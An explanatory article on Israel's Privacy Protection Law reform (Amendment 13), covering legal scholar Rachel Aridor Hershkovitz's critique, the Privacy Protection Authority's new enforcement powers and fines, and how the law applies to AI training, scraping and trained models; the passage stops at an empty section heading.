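# Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz on Israel's Privacy Protection Law Reform and AI

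## The 1981 law and the campaign to modernise it

Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz is an Israeli legal scholar and a senior researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, an independent research institute in Jerusalem. Much of her work concerns the reform of the Privacy Protection Law, the 1981 statute that governs intrusions into private life and the use of computer databases in Israel. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a broad revision, Amendment 13, in August 2024, and it came into force a year later. Aridor Hershkovitz considers the amendment necessary but incomplete. In her view, it brought far more data under the law and gave the regulator real powers, but barely changed the rules that determine which uses of data are lawful.

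Her Israel Democracy Institute staff profile, *Dr. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz*, lists a master's degree in intellectual property and antitrust law from New York University and a doctorate from the University of Haifa. Her doctoral research compared American and English regulation to find the legal tools best suited to protecting cybersecurity. She has since worked on medical data, employee monitoring, social networks and artificial intelligence. During the COVID-19 pandemic she helped oppose the use of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, to trace contacts and enforce quarantine.

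She began working on privacy reform in 2016, when the institute convened lawyers, academics, technologists and officials to draft a new law. Three years later Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2019), in *Privacy Protection Bill, 2019-5779*, proposed replacing the 1981 statute with their own text. She then attended most of the parliamentary hearings on Amendment 13. Her fullest account of them is in Aridor Hershkovitz (2026), *תיקון 13 לחוק הגנת הפרטיות* (*Reforming Privacy Law in Israel*), a Hebrew book that goes through the amendment part by part and relies mainly on the committee's minutes. She had a rival draft of her own, so her descriptions of what the other participants wanted come from someone with a position in the debate.

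Personal data means information about a person who is identified or could be identified with reasonable effort, and that person is the data subject. The controller decides what a database is used for. A processor, which Israeli law calls a "holder", is an outside party that handles the data for the controller. For example, a hospital is the controller of its patients' records, and the company that stores them on its servers is a processor. Israeli reformers usually measure their law against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016.

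### One law for two kinds of privacy

The government's original 1980 bill dealt with what Aridor Hershkovitz calls classic privacy, meaning intrusions by one person on another, such as reading someone's letters or eavesdropping on them with a device. It did not cover databases. In January 1981, members of the Knesset's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee (the Committee) began to worry that the bill left out computers. They appointed a panel of experts under their chairman, David Glass, and added ten sections to the bill on its advice. They had modest databases in mind, such as the answers a political party collects door to door or the notes a doctor at a health fund enters after an examination.

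The law still covers both classic privacy and data protection, which most countries put in separate statutes. Chapter A forbids infringing another person's privacy without consent and gives a closed list of the acts that count as infringements. Chapter B originally required databases to be registered, limited the use of data to the lawful purpose for which the database existed, and let people inspect and correct the data held about them. Classic privacy goes back to an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who disliked newspaper gossip about themselves and their friends and argued for a right "to be let alone". Data protection concerns people's control over information that others hold about them.

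Aridor Hershkovitz argues that the shared statute matters because Chapter B has no list of legal grounds, which are reasons, such as a contract or a legal duty, that make a use of data lawful. Lawyers therefore have to go back to Chapter A's list of infringements. If a use of data matches nothing on that list, it is allowed without anyone's consent. If it does match, the data subject's informed consent is enough to permit it. The list was drawn up with eavesdroppers in mind, but courts have read it so broadly that very few uses of data fall outside it, and it therefore governs what a company may do with its customer records. In the leading case, *Ventura*, the registrar of databases had refused to register a collection of records on dishonoured cheques and promissory notes, meant for circulation among businesses. The court gave the phrase "private affairs" in Chapter A its everyday meaning,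 which includes a person's name, address, telephone number and place of work.

Amendment 13 did not change this arrangement. Aridor Hershkovitz attributes the harm to the combination of the two-part design and the missing grounds, which suggests that a Chapter B with its own list of grounds could share a statute with Chapter A without much trouble. The group behind the 2019 bill also treated combining the two kinds of privacy in one law as an open question, and it was among the first they considered.

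### Patches, and pressure from Europe

The Knesset amended the database rules in 1996, after a rise in leaks. Amendment 4 imposed a duty to secure data, widened the registrar's powers and introduced a category of "sensitive information". It also exempted databases kept for personal use and simple lists of customers' contact details. Amendment 9, in 2007, required informed consent, meaning that people must have the information they reasonably need before they agree. It also allowed courts to award compensation without proof of damage.

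The statute went unchanged for seventeen years after 2007. Aridor Hershkovitz points out that the first iPhone and the first Kindle came out that year, and WhatsApp, Instagram and TikTok all came later. Members of the Knesset proposed bills on employers' surveillance of staff, on reporting data breaches, on children's privacy and, repeatedly, on a right to be forgotten, but none passed. The government did issue detailed security regulations in 2017, which took effect in 2018. They apply to every organisation, public or private, that handles digital personal data, and become stricter with the size of the database, the sensitivity of its contents and the number of people with access. The regulations spelled out the duty to guard data but added nothing about which uses of data are permitted.

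Meanwhile, the GDPR had changed the European rules. It gave people new rights to have their data erased or moved to another service, restricted decisions made entirely by machine, and allowed regulators to impose heavy fines. It also applies to organisations outside the European Union that handle the data of people inside it. The EU makes it easy to transfer data to countries whose law it recognises as adequate, which gives foreign governments a commercial reason to copy the GDPR. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this influence the "Brussels effect". Aridor Hershkovitz's examples include Japan and South Korea, which both revised their laws in 2020 to win recognition.

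Israel had held that recognition since 2011 but risked losing it. Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler warned in 2019 that the European Commission was reconsidering its decision because the gap between the GDPR and Israeli law kept growing, and Europe was Israel's main export market. In 2023 the Knesset approved a stopgap, regulations giving additional rights to people whose data are in a database that also contains data from the European Economic Area (Israel Tech Policy Institute, *Overview of Amendment No 13*, 2024). An Israeli's rights could therefore depend on whether the same database also held Europeans' data. The Union confirmed Israel's status in January 2024, while Amendment 13 was still in committee. Aridor Hershkovitz reports that the promise to pass the amendment had some influence on the talks.

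### From the 2011 bill to Amendment 13

Amendment 13 began as a bill about enforcement. In January 2007, a Justice Ministry team known as the Schoffman committee recommended fewer registration duties and stronger powers for the registrar. Dvash (2021), who coordinated the team, traces what became of its advice in *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill (Amendment 14), 2021*. The government turned the recommendations on the registrar's powers into a bill, Amendment 12, which passed its first reading in November 2011. The Committee held a single meeting on it, in June 2012.

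The dispute that would dominate the hearings a decade later had already come up at that meeting. Orit Koren, a deputy attorney general, said the ministry was preparing other changes to the law separately. David Rotem, then the Committee's chair, wanted all the changes handled together and told the officials that they had an art of dragging laws out for years. Aridor Hershkovitz calls his remark a prophecy that seems to have fulfilled itself. Yoram Hacohen, the head of the regulator, said his office had to face very powerful public and private bodies using rules from 1981. The Knesset dissolved that October and the bill lapsed.

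The government tried again in February 2018 with much the same bill, now numbered Amendment 13 and with a new chapter on supervising security agencies. It passed its first reading in March, but the Knesset dissolved in December before the Committee had discussed it.

In the second half of 2020 the Justice Ministry took up the rest of the Schoffman advice. It published a memorandum proposing to update the law's definitions and cut back registration. In Israel, a memorandum is a draft that a ministry publishes for public comment before the government tables a bill. In November 2021 the cabinet approved a bill combining this memorandum with the 2018 text, and in January 2022 the government published it as Amendment 14. After another election, a ministerial committee decided in April 2023 to let the new Knesset continue with the bill, according to DataGuidance's notice *Israel*.

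Hearings began at the request of Israel's National Security Council on 4 December 2023, two months into the war that followed the attack of 7 October. The Committee approved the text on 21 July 2024. Until then, according to Goldfarb's *Amendment 13 to the Israeli Privacy Protection Law* (2024), everyone had mistakenly called it Amendment 14. The full Knesset passed it on 5 August 2024, and it took effect after a one-year delay, on 14 August 2025, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law*.

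### What the participants wanted

The Justice Ministry's legislation department insisted on a partial amendment, on the understanding that a substantive one would soon follow. It had explained in the 2020 memorandum that questions such as legal grounds and the rights of data subjects needed a delicate balance of interests, and that the ministry did not want to delay urgent bills that were ready. The Privacy Protection Authority (the Authority), the regulator within the Justice Ministry, mainly wanted its supervisory and enforcement powers quickly, so that it could do its job even under a deficient law.

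Aridor Hershkovitz describes the Committee as more ambitious than either. It wanted to bring the law as close to European rules as possible without putting burdens on small and medium-sized firms that they could not bear. It also distrusted the Authority's role as regulator of both companies and the state, and feared that the Authority would be weak against government bodies. At the 2012 meeting, Rotem and another member, Isaac Herzog, had already asked what the regulator could do to ministries, and someone in the room called the state the biggest leaker of all. Simcha Rothman, who chaired the Committee in 2023 and 2024, raised the same concern.

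Aridor Hershkovitz's institute, the Israel Democracy Institute, objected to the ministry's sequence before the first hearing. In a letter to the Committee dated 30 November 2023, *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות (תיקון 14), התשפ"ב–2022* (2023), it argued that the bill had to come together with reform of the substantive law. A week later it gave an example. The bill carefully defined specially sensitive data, a category that covers matters such as health and political opinions. Without substantive reform, the institute argued, the definition would affect only registration, the size of fines and the level of security required. The institute thought it should also affect what a controller may do with such data and how, but the bill had no rule on that.

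I find the objection easier to accept than the ministry's case for speed.

The narrow bills of 2011 and 2018 contained no substantive reform to slow them down, but both lapsed when the Knesset dissolved. Amendment 13, however, passed during wartime, and a bill that reopened every rule on the use of data might not have.

The government's text was fairly thin when it reached the Committee, which expanded it considerably. Aridor Hershkovitz credits the Committee with, among other things, the duty on many organisations to appoint a privacy protection officer, and she praises the ministry and the Authority for listening to criticism. She regrets that so few legislators took part, and writes that Rothman often sat alone. The attendance list for 18 June 2024 in the Knesset's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 347 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2024), is consistent with her account, at least for that day. He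 was the only Committee member present, along with officials from the Authority and the ministry.

### The promised second bill

The 2020 memorandum had promised a further draft "in the coming months" that would add legal grounds beyond consent and statutory authority, extend the rights of data subjects, and make controllers and processors more accountable. Dvash recorded that the ministry repeated the promise in its notes to the 2021 bill. By the time of the hearings, officials were calling the missing draft "Amendment 15".

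In 2022 Gilad Kariv, then the Committee's chairman, introduced a substantive bill of his own, *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות*. *Amendment 15 to the Privacy Protection Act?*, a client note from the law firm AYR, described it as a way around the government. Aridor Hershkovitz says the bill was based mainly on the institute's 2019 draft. Its first clause addressed the problem with Chapter A. It would have replaced the words "without his consent" in the law's ban on infringing privacy with "except under the provisions of this law". The Knesset did not enact the bill.

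The Justice Ministry had still not published its draft when her book came out in March 2026. By 2 December 2026 it had released the draft, Amendment 15, for public comment, some six years after promising it. According to Israelinfo's Russian-language news report *Право на забвение*, the draft covers all three subjects on the 2020 list, with new legal grounds, a right to erasure and compulsory risk assessments for certain databases. Consent would have to be voluntary as well as informed, and people could withdraw it at any time. NEWSru.co.il's *Минюст Израиля опубликовал проект закона о "праве быть забытым"* (2026) adds that the law would for the first time expressly cover foreign companies that serve an Israeli audience.

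Much of this matches the recommendations in her book. Israelinfo notes that the draft omits the European rights to move one's data to another service and to object to decisions that algorithms make without human involvement. Aridor Hershkovitz had asked for a broader right to move data than Europe's, and for a right to an explanation of automated decisions. She had also asked the ministry to work out the next amendment in direct talks with outside experts, because she thought publishing a memorandum and collecting comments by a deadline was too formal to do much good. The draft is now at that comment stage, and the government has not yet brought it before the Knesset.

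## The Privacy Protection Authority's new enforcement powers

Before Amendment 13, the Authority's strongest power over a database was to refuse to register it. The old law required registration for any database that covered more than 10,000 people, contained sensitive information, or held data that people had neither supplied themselves nor agreed to hand over. Public bodies and direct-mail services also had to register their databases. Running such a database without registration was unlawful, so a refusal effectively banned the use of its data. The head of the Authority could refuse if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the database was or might be used for illegal acts, or that its data had been collected unlawfully.

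Aridor Hershkovitz recounts that officials said in the hearings that they seldom refused registration. They mostly used the power to make registration conditional on following the Authority's instructions. This troubled the Committee because the law said so little about which uses of data were lawful that one official had to decide, and outsiders could not see the reasoning. Her example is a company that records customer calls. A caller is told that the recording is for quality control and better service, and stays on the line. It is unclear whether the caller has given informed consent for an AI system to learn from the conversation. No rule settled the question, and the head of the Authority could block the database based on a personal interpretation.

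### Registration and notification

The government's bill kept the registration requirement for private companies but raised the thresholds to 100,000 people for most of the old categories and 500,000 for databases of specially sensitive data. Speakers from business and civil society thought the requirement was still too broad. A car insurer that receives an accident report, for instance, also receives data about the other drivers and the witnesses, who probably don't know the insurer has it. Under the bill, a company with a large database could have to register it because it contains such data.

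The critics added that most Western countries have no such duty, and that countries with one tend to have lower income per head and lower democracy scores. That correlation is weak evidence of whether registration works. They made a better argument from history. In the early 1970s there were few databases, and a register helped a regulator find the risky ones. Now almost every organisation has several, so a regulator learns very little about risk from knowing that a database exists. The European Union dropped its general duty to notify regulators for much the same reason.

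The Authority replied that without a register it would struggle to tell which databases to examine closely. Aridor Hershkovitz, who argued the point in the hearing, doubts that this is still true. She would rather require organisations to carry out a privacy impact assessment (a written study of the risks) before they start using the data, and to appoint a privacy protection officer. Both requirements would make organisations think about privacy from the outset and under clear rules. Registration is easy to avoid because a company can split its data into databases that each stay under the threshold, or do as it likes until it reaches the threshold.

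Her alternative seems better for the people whose data are at stake, at least in an organisation that takes it seriously. But it does less to solve the Authority's problem, because a regulator learns nothing from an internal assessment until it asks for one, and it still has to know whom to ask. The Committee compromised by making officers compulsory for many organisations, leaving out impact assessments, and replacing most registration with a simpler duty to notify.

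Two kinds of controller must now register their databases. The first is public bodies, because the state collects data by compulsion and the Committee thought citizens should be able to find out what it holds. A database about a public body's own employees is exempt, but one about job applicants is not. The second is data brokers that hold data on more than 10,000 people. A data broker is an organisation whose main purpose is to collect personal data in order to pass it on as a business or for payment. A shop chain that sells its customer club when it closes down or merges is not a broker, because selling data is not its main purpose. Only controllers have to register. An earlier version might also have covered processors, but participants pointed out that a cloud company does not know what its customers store.

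Those who still have to register a database must get permission before using it, as they did before Amendment 13, which only shortened the wait from 90 days to 60. The Israel Tech Policy Institute gives the example of a civil servant who organises an awareness day for people with special needs and wants to list the participants in a spreadsheet. On the institute's reading, because the list is a public body's database about people who are not its employees, the civil servant must apply for registration and then wait for approval or for the 60 days to pass before editing it.

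Controllers of databases that don't have to be registered must notify the Authority if the database contains specially sensitive data on 100,000 people or more. They have 30 days from when the database meets that condition. The notice must include contact details for the controller and for any privacy protection officer the law requires, along with a copy of the database definitions document. The 2017 security regulations require controllers to keep this internal document, which records what data they collect, why, who processes them, whether they go abroad and what the main security risks are. The notification duty can apply to a political party or a religious association with a large membership list. The Justice Minister can exempt types of database from it with the Committee's approval.

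The Authority also wanted the notice to explain, wherever the use infringed privacy, how the controller had obtained consent or what else authorized the use. Officials said this would help them pick out the worrying cases from the many notices they expected. The Committee refused because every controller would have needed a lawyer's opinion to answer, and because the Authority could already demand the information when it had a reason.

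The Authority also asked to keep its power to order the registration of exempt databases. Its legal adviser explained that officials could then give a controller instructions quickly, without opening an enforcement case. Rothman, the Committee's chair, objected that they would be stopping a controller without having found a breach. Aridor Hershkovitz thinks the Committee was right to refuse, but she is fairly sympathetic to the officials. They had no clear rules on lawful use to enforce, so they looked for other ways to tell controllers what to do.

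### Privacy protection officers

The officer grew out of a dispute over an older post, the database manager. The old law made the manager answerable for breaches but left the manager's duties to the regulations. Large organisations spread the work among several people and had trouble finding anyone willing to take the title. The Committee and speakers from business and civil society preferred an officer on the European model. The Justice Ministry's representative agreed that an officer would make the manager redundant, but did not want to abolish the manager's post until the law provided a replacement.

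The Committee then added the officer. In private organisations, the controller now counts as the manager. Public bodies keep the separate role because Rothman thought it unrealistic to expect a minister or a mayor to know the details of a database. Local authorities complained that they had no budget for several new posts, so if a public body appoints no manager, its director general is responsible.

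Amendment 13 uses both fixed criteria and a test of risk to decide who needs an officer. Public bodies must appoint one, as must data brokers with data on more than 10,000 people. The law sets no numerical threshold for other organisations, which need an officer if their main business involves regular, systematic, large-scale monitoring of people, as with mobile phone companies, or large-scale use of specially sensitive data, as with banks, insurers, hospitals and health funds.

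A fixed number is easy to check, but a company can arrange to stay below it. A test of scale and purpose is harder to avoid, though a medium-sized company may not know whether its use of data is "large". The compromise leaves most of this uncertainty with private firms outside the obvious sectors, the group the Committee had said it wanted to protect from regulatory burdens.

### Financial sanctions

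A financial sanction is a monetary penalty that the Authority itself imposes, without a criminal trial. The amount depends on the breach and can rise with the sensitivity of the data and, for some breaches, the size of the database. Aridor Hershkovitz sees a weakness in the link to size because the law still attaches duties to "databases", and the controller largely decides what counts as one database. An organisation could therefore arrange its data to reduce a future penalty.

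The penalties also have a ceiling, which Or-Hof's *Charting its own path* puts at 5% of annual turnover. A firm with a turnover of NIS 3 million could face a penalty of at most NIS 150,000, less than the NIS 256,000 that the Authority demanded from a health fund in July 2026. The Authority could impose that larger amount only on a firm with a turnover of at least NIS 5.12 million. The ceiling therefore matters to small businesses, and hardly at all to a bank or a large insurer.

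The Authority can penalise some breaches as soon as it finds them. For others, it must first warn the controller and can impose a penalty only if the controller fails to fix the breach. The Committee pressed for a warning when it discussed purpose limitation, the rule that data may be used only for the purpose set for them. The ministry's draft referred to the purpose for which the data were "delivered", but nobody present could say with confidence what that purpose was in hard cases, such as data that a company had collected from public websites. Rothman told the officials that they could not fine controllers without a warning when the rule was so unclear. The ministry withdrew the clause and later proposed different wording.

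Controllers also face private lawsuits. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute, people can now claim up to NIS 10,000 for certain breaches of the database rules without proving damage. Before suing over an unregistered database, a person must demand that the controller register it and then wait 90 days. A controller who gave a defective notice when collecting data gets 30 days to correct it before being sued. The institute expects more lawsuits. It reviewed 293 judgments on invasion of privacy from the previous decade, when plaintiffs in such cases could already seek compensation without proving damage, and found that they had done so in all but one. Amendment 13 also removed the special two-year time limit on privacy suits.

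### Checks on the Authority

A controller who is unsure whether a use of data complies with the law can ask the Authority for a preliminary opinion. This is more orderly than the old practice of attaching instructions to a registration, since the controller chooses to ask and gets an answer to a defined question. But the answer still depends on how the Authority interprets the same unclear rules.

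The courts act as an outside check on the Authority's powers. A sanctioned body can appeal, and the Authority needs a court order to make a controller delete data or stop processing it. An order made without hearing the other side is subject to a 48-hour limit.

The Authority can act more directly against registered databases. It kept its powers to refuse registration and to suspend or cancel a registration after a breach. The suspension power alarmed local authorities because a breach by an outside supplier could stop a town from using a database that its residents depend on. The Authority promised to use the power sparingly but would not accept fines alone, saying that suspension was one of its few effective tools against public bodies that kept breaking the law. Aridor Hershkovitz notes that the officials gave the Committee no figures on how often they had used it. The Committee let the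 Authority keep the power, provided that its head is persuaded that the step is necessary in the circumstances and hears the controller or processor first.

### Discretion, and the Authority's place in government

Aridor Hershkovitz's first worry is that these powers give the Authority too much discretion. The law still has no list of legal grounds for processing data, and the courts adopted their broad reading of "private affairs" when the regulator had little power to enforce it. The Authority could now adopt the same reading, fine controllers on that basis and prevent many ordinary uses of data. She also fears that businesses that want to comply will not know how.

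Like the Committee, she also worries that the Authority may be weak against government bodies because it is a unit of the Justice Ministry. A government decision of October 2022 recognised the Authority's independence in using its legal powers and set qualifications for its head. The Committee still doubted that a refusal to register would hold against a public body that answers, directly or indirectly, to the ministry or the attorney general. It therefore insisted that disputes over the Authority's enforcement decisions go to court even when the other side is a public body. Otherwise the government could have settled them through its internal procedure for disputes between departments.

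That safeguard helps only once the Authority has opened a case. Officials who work inside the ministry might choose not to open a difficult case against a colleague's department, and no court would learn of it.

### Enforcement since August 2025

The Authority imposed its first financial sanction under the new powers on 21 July 2026, eleven months after they took effect. It fined Meuhedet, one of Israel's health funds, NIS 256,000 (about $83,000) for failing to report a serious security incident immediately. Trabelsi (2026), in *לראשונה: קנס לקופ"ח מאוחדת*, a report in the business daily Globes, called it the first sanction since the amendment took effect. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israel Issues First-of-Its-Kind Administrative Fine for Failure to Report*, describe it more narrowly, as the first for a failure to report. They stress that the fine was for the failure to report and not for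 the breach itself, and take this as a sign that the Authority does not regard reporting as a formality.

In the autumn, the city of Beit Shemesh had to pay NIS 64,000 after a fault in a system run through an outside supplier left residents' welfare records accessible through the municipal website, according to Silon (2026) in *עיריית בית שמש נקנסה בעקבות חשיפת מידע של 4,600 תושבים*. Maariv's report, *הפרצה המביכה בעיריית בית שמש* (2026), adds that medical information was accessible. The Authority ruled that the supplier was a processor and that the city had broken the security regulations. In October, the Authority found that the insurer Menora Mivtachim was more than two weeks late in reporting that an insurance agent had gained access to customers' data without authorisation. Silon (2026) reports in *מנורה מבטחים תיקנס ב-256 אלף ש' בשל עיכוב בדיווח על אירוע אבטחה* that the penalty was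 again NIS 256,000.

| Body | Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Meuhedet (health fund) | Failure to report a serious incident immediately | NIS 256,000 |
| Beit Shemesh (municipality) | Security failings that exposed the data of about 4,600 residents | NIS 64,000 |
| Menora Mivtachim (insurer) | Report more than two weeks late | NIS 256,000 |

The penalty for each late report was four times the penalty for exposing welfare and medical records. The Beit Shemesh penalty comes to about NIS 14 per affected resident.

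In late July, Trabelsi (2026) reported in *מאה חברות בדרך לקנסות ענק* that about 100 organisations were under investigation over matters such as faulty reports of cyber incidents. By 10 November the Authority had opened 178 proceedings against banks, health funds and local authorities, according to figures Trabelsi obtained for *שנה וחצי לתיקון 13* (2026).

The record so far supports the worry about discretion only indirectly. All three penalties rest on the detailed security regulations of 2017, and none depended on whether a use of data was lawful. This fits Aridor Hershkovitz's account of the gap, since a regulator without clear rules on lawful use might well start with the rules that are clear. But it also means that the Authority has not stretched a vague rule to punish someone in these cases. A simpler explanation for this pattern is that late reports are easy to prove, so any new enforcer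 would start with them.

The three penalties are some evidence against her concern about the Authority's weakness towards the state. Two fell on public bodies, a health fund and a city council, and the health fund paid the same as a private insurer for the same kind of failure. But the fear raised in the Committee was mainly about bodies close to the Justice Ministry. The health fund and the city council are some distance from it, and none of the penalties was against a government ministry.

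## How the law applies to AI systems that use personal data

Israel's AI policy relies largely on existing law and sector regulators, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Privacy Protection Law governs personal data, and its general rules apply to an AI developer much as they do to a shop with a customer list.

The Authority explained how it interprets those rules in a draft guideline, *תחולת הוראות חוק הגנת הפרטיות על מערכות בינה מלאכותית* (2025), dated 28 April 2025 and published two days later. It intended to use the guideline as a basis for enforcement under Amendment 13, according to EBN's *Draft Guidance from the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority* (2025). The Authority does not seem to have issued a final version, and Aridor Hershkovitz still cited it as a draft in March 2026.

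Aridor Hershkovitz and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, her co-author on the 2019 bill, wrote an opinion on the draft, which the Israel Democracy Institute (2025) sent to the Authority on 3 August 2025. They agreed that AI's use of personal data needs regulation, but thought that much of the draft went further than the statute allows.

### Collecting the data

Amendment 13 added section 8(d), which bars a controller from processing personal data in a database if the data were created, received, accumulated or collected in breach of the privacy law or another law on data processing. The controller also may not let anyone else process such data on its behalf.

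There are two exceptions. The first protects a controller that received the data from someone else and neither knew nor should have known that the supplier had acted unlawfully. It covers only the processing done before the controller knew or should have known. The second exempts trivial breaches, even when the controller received the data from someone else and knew of the breach. The government's bill exempted a controller only if it was innocent and the breach was trivial. The Committee made either condition sufficient, so a developer that unknowingly buys a dataset collected in serious breach of the law is not liable for having used it.

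It is less clear what the developer must do once it learns the truth. It has to stop training on the files, but it may already have trained a model on them, and Section 8(d) does not mention models. The Authority's draft applies the law to any model that in fact stores or processes personal data, which suggests that the developer's duty depends on whether the model still contains any.

The Committee worried mainly that nobody could say with confidence when collection is unlawful, since the law has no list of legal grounds. The Justice Ministry replied that it was not adding any prohibitions. A private organisation could still do whatever the law did not forbid, and a public body could do what the law authorised. For example, nobody could put a photograph in a database if they had taken it in a private place without consent. The Committee was not satisfied, and required the Authority to hear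 the controller and order it to stop before imposing a penalty. The Committee also exempted processors from the ban. Otherwise, a company that handles a hospital's records would have had to investigate how the hospital had collected them.

### Scraping

Scraping did not fit the first exception well, because that exception protects a controller that received data from another party, and a scraper takes data without being given it.

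Aridor Hershkovitz illustrates the debate with the example of the tax authority, which searches social networks for people who hide income. Suppose a cosmetician works from home and does not report her earnings. A customer recommends her on Facebook without her knowledge or consent, and the tax authority collects the post. If the customer had no right to publish the information, the tax authority might be holding unlawfully collected data.

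Rothman answered that anyone who publicly posts something that others can scrape has given it to the public. On that view, the tax authority received the post from the customer and had no reason to know that the cosmetician had not agreed. Aridor Hershkovitz concludes that the exception covers scraping.

This debate was about scraping in general, not about training AI. A tax inspector looks for particular people and can read the posts about them, whereas an AI developer may copy millions of posts without reading any. The developer almost certainly knows that some of those posts describe people who never agreed. A court could accept Rothman's answer for the tax authority and still find that the developer should have known.

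The Authority's draft is much stricter. It treats scraping personal data for an AI system, including for training, as an unlawful infringement of privacy unless the data subject has given informed consent. When people post about themselves, the Authority would infer consent to other general uses only if the site's terms do not limit the data to a specific purpose and the person has not restricted who can see the post. Even then, it would not usually infer consent to AI training, because people cannot be expected to know what a complex system will do with their posts. For instance, a developer could not train a facial recognition system on names and photographs from a social network. Consent is even harder to infer when the post is about someone else, as with the cosmetician.

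The draft does not strictly contradict Rothman, who asked whether a scraper is responsible for a breach by the person who posted the data. The Authority asks whether the scraper itself commits a breach. A developer could therefore be liable for its own breach even if it is not responsible for the poster's.

In their written opinion, Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler objected that the Committee had discussed scraping several times and never agreed to such a reading. They thought this reading would in effect abolish implied consent, which the statute recognises. They also warned that developers might leave Israeli data out of global models, which could then be inaccurate or biased about Israelis, and that the rule could paralyse AI innovation in Israel. These effects are plausible, but the opinion contains no evidence of how large they would be.

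The Authority also wants social networks, dating services and sales sites to take adequate measures against unlawful scraping. These platforms must immediately report any unlawful scraping of their users' data as a serious security incident. The opinion calls the duty to prevent scraping vague and perhaps unworkable, and adds that it could strengthen the platforms' exclusive control over their users' data. The reporting duty could be expensive, as it was for Meuhedet.

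### Training on recorded calls

Aridor Hershkovitz uses the example of a recorded customer call to ask whether a customer who stays on the line after a notice about quality control and better service has given informed consent to AI training.

Consent matters only if the use infringes privacy under Chapter A. It probably does, because the courts read "private affairs" broadly and customers often discuss their accounts or their health. Consent may be implied, so staying on the line could count, but it must also be informed. "Better service" might cover software that checks whether staff answered correctly. It is hard to argue that it covers a voice bot meant to replace the staff, or a product that the company sells to other firms.

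Purpose limitation is a separate obstacle, because section 8(b) allows a controller to process data only for the purpose lawfully set for the database. The company could have included AI training when it set up the database, and Aridor Hershkovitz expects controllers to write long, vague lists of purposes to allow for later uses. But listing AI training in an internal document does not inform the caller about it.

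Under the Authority's draft, the company would probably lose. Before collecting data for an AI system or relying on consent, a controller would have to explain the risks and each purpose, including training the algorithm. It would also have to describe how the system works and the types and sources of data it may use. It would have to tell callers that they are speaking to a bot if that could materially affect their decision to consent. If a use is more complex or goes beyond what the person would reasonably expect, the Authority wants a fuller explanation and a clearer sign of agreement. A separate opt-in would be one such sign, but staying on the line does not count as an opt-in.

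Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler replied that the Authority was adding to the statute. Section 11 lists what a controller must tell people when it asks them for data, and the Knesset had just revised that list. The list includes the purpose, the recipients and the consequences of refusing, but not the risks or how an AI system works. The Authority had taken these additions partly from its own 2022 position paper, which cannot override legislation. They also pointed out that the Israeli rules on purpose do not refer to reasonable expectations. A controller may not use data for an unstated purpose, however close it is to the stated one.

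They seem right about section 11. The Authority has a better argument on consent, which is a separate requirement. A person may reasonably need to know about a risk before agreeing to it, whether or not section 11 mentions risks. The opinion also criticised the Authority for relying on a draft statement about consent. That objection is weaker now, because the Authority published a final opinion on consent in February 2026 after a year-long consultation, according to AYR's *Israel's Privacy Authority Issues Landmark Guidance on Consent* (2026).

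Aridor Hershkovitz wants the Knesset to add legal grounds besides consent for using personal data, let people withdraw consent, and allow uses close to the original purpose. She argues that controllers often cannot know in advance how they will use data, and that AI will make this worse. Under her proposals, the company might not need the caller's consent to train on the recorded call. It could argue that training is close enough to its original purpose, or that its interest in training outweighs the caller's privacy. If it relied on the second argument, the caller could object on personal grounds, such as health or financial circumstances. The company would probably win more often than under the Authority's draft.

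The recording also contains data about people other than the caller. The employee who took the call is on it too, and Aridor Hershkovitz notes that an employee's consent carries little weight because of the employer's power. The caller may also mention a relative, who never heard the notice.

At the hearings, critics of an earlier version of the purpose rule warned that it could stop a controller from anonymising data unless the controller had named anonymisation as a purpose. That would be particularly bad for AI, since removing names from recordings before training is an obvious way to protect callers. The Authority encourages technical safeguards, and in late December 2025 it published a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, which reduce the privacy risks of an AI system while keeping it useful (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Israeli Privacy Regulator Issues Guidelines on Privacy-Enhancing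 Technologies in AI Systems*).

### The trained model

In *פרטיות ובינה מלאכותית*, an article on privacy and AI, the legal scholar Michael Birnhack distinguishes the general patterns a system learns from the conclusions it draws about a person. The system reaches a conclusion, such as a classification or a prediction, by comparing that person's data with the patterns. The Authority quotes this account in its draft.

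Ynetnews' *How AI threatens our privacy* reports that the Authority has warned about models that retain traces of their training data. In the draft, the Authority applies the law to such models even if they hold personal data by mistake. It also tells controllers to prepare for attacks that extract or reconstruct training data, and to set rules for employees who type personal data into outside services such as ChatGPT.

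Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler object that the law's database rules cover only personal data in a database, and that a statistical model is not a database. Their disagreement with the Authority may be smaller than it seems, because the Authority refers only to models that store or process personal data. But the objection matters when a model has memorised someone's telephone number. The law gives people a right to inspect the data that a database holds about them, but a model has no record that a controller could open and show them.

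The opinion also calls on the Authority to distinguish between training, the model, the finished system and its use, and to match its requirements to the level of risk. The authors argue that a tool that forecasts a shop's stock should not face the same requirements as one that ranks hospital patients by urgency. The draft makes some distinctions of this kind. For example, it recommends a privacy impact assessment before any use of AI with personal data, but emphasizes it more for high-risk systems. The authors are right that the draft gives few criteria for identifying high-risk systems.

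The Authority acknowledges that Israeli law does not generally require such assessments, but presents them as the best way for an organisation to show that it complies. It tells boards of companies whose core business is processing personal data to treat AI as a major issue. It also thinks that organisations that train AI models will very likely have to appoint a privacy protection officer. Aridor Hershkovitz supports compulsory assessments, so she disagrees less about the aim than about who should impose them. In the opinion, she and Shwartz Altshuler accuse the Authority of trying to change the law without legislation, which they call a problem of authority.

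The law does not treat a list of up to 100,000 people as a database if it contains only names, addresses and contact details and the controller has no other data on those people. The duty to secure data therefore does not apply to such lists. Aridor Hershkovitz warns in her book that attackers can use AI to imitate ordinary messages, which makes a stolen contact list more useful for fraud.

### Output and automated decisions

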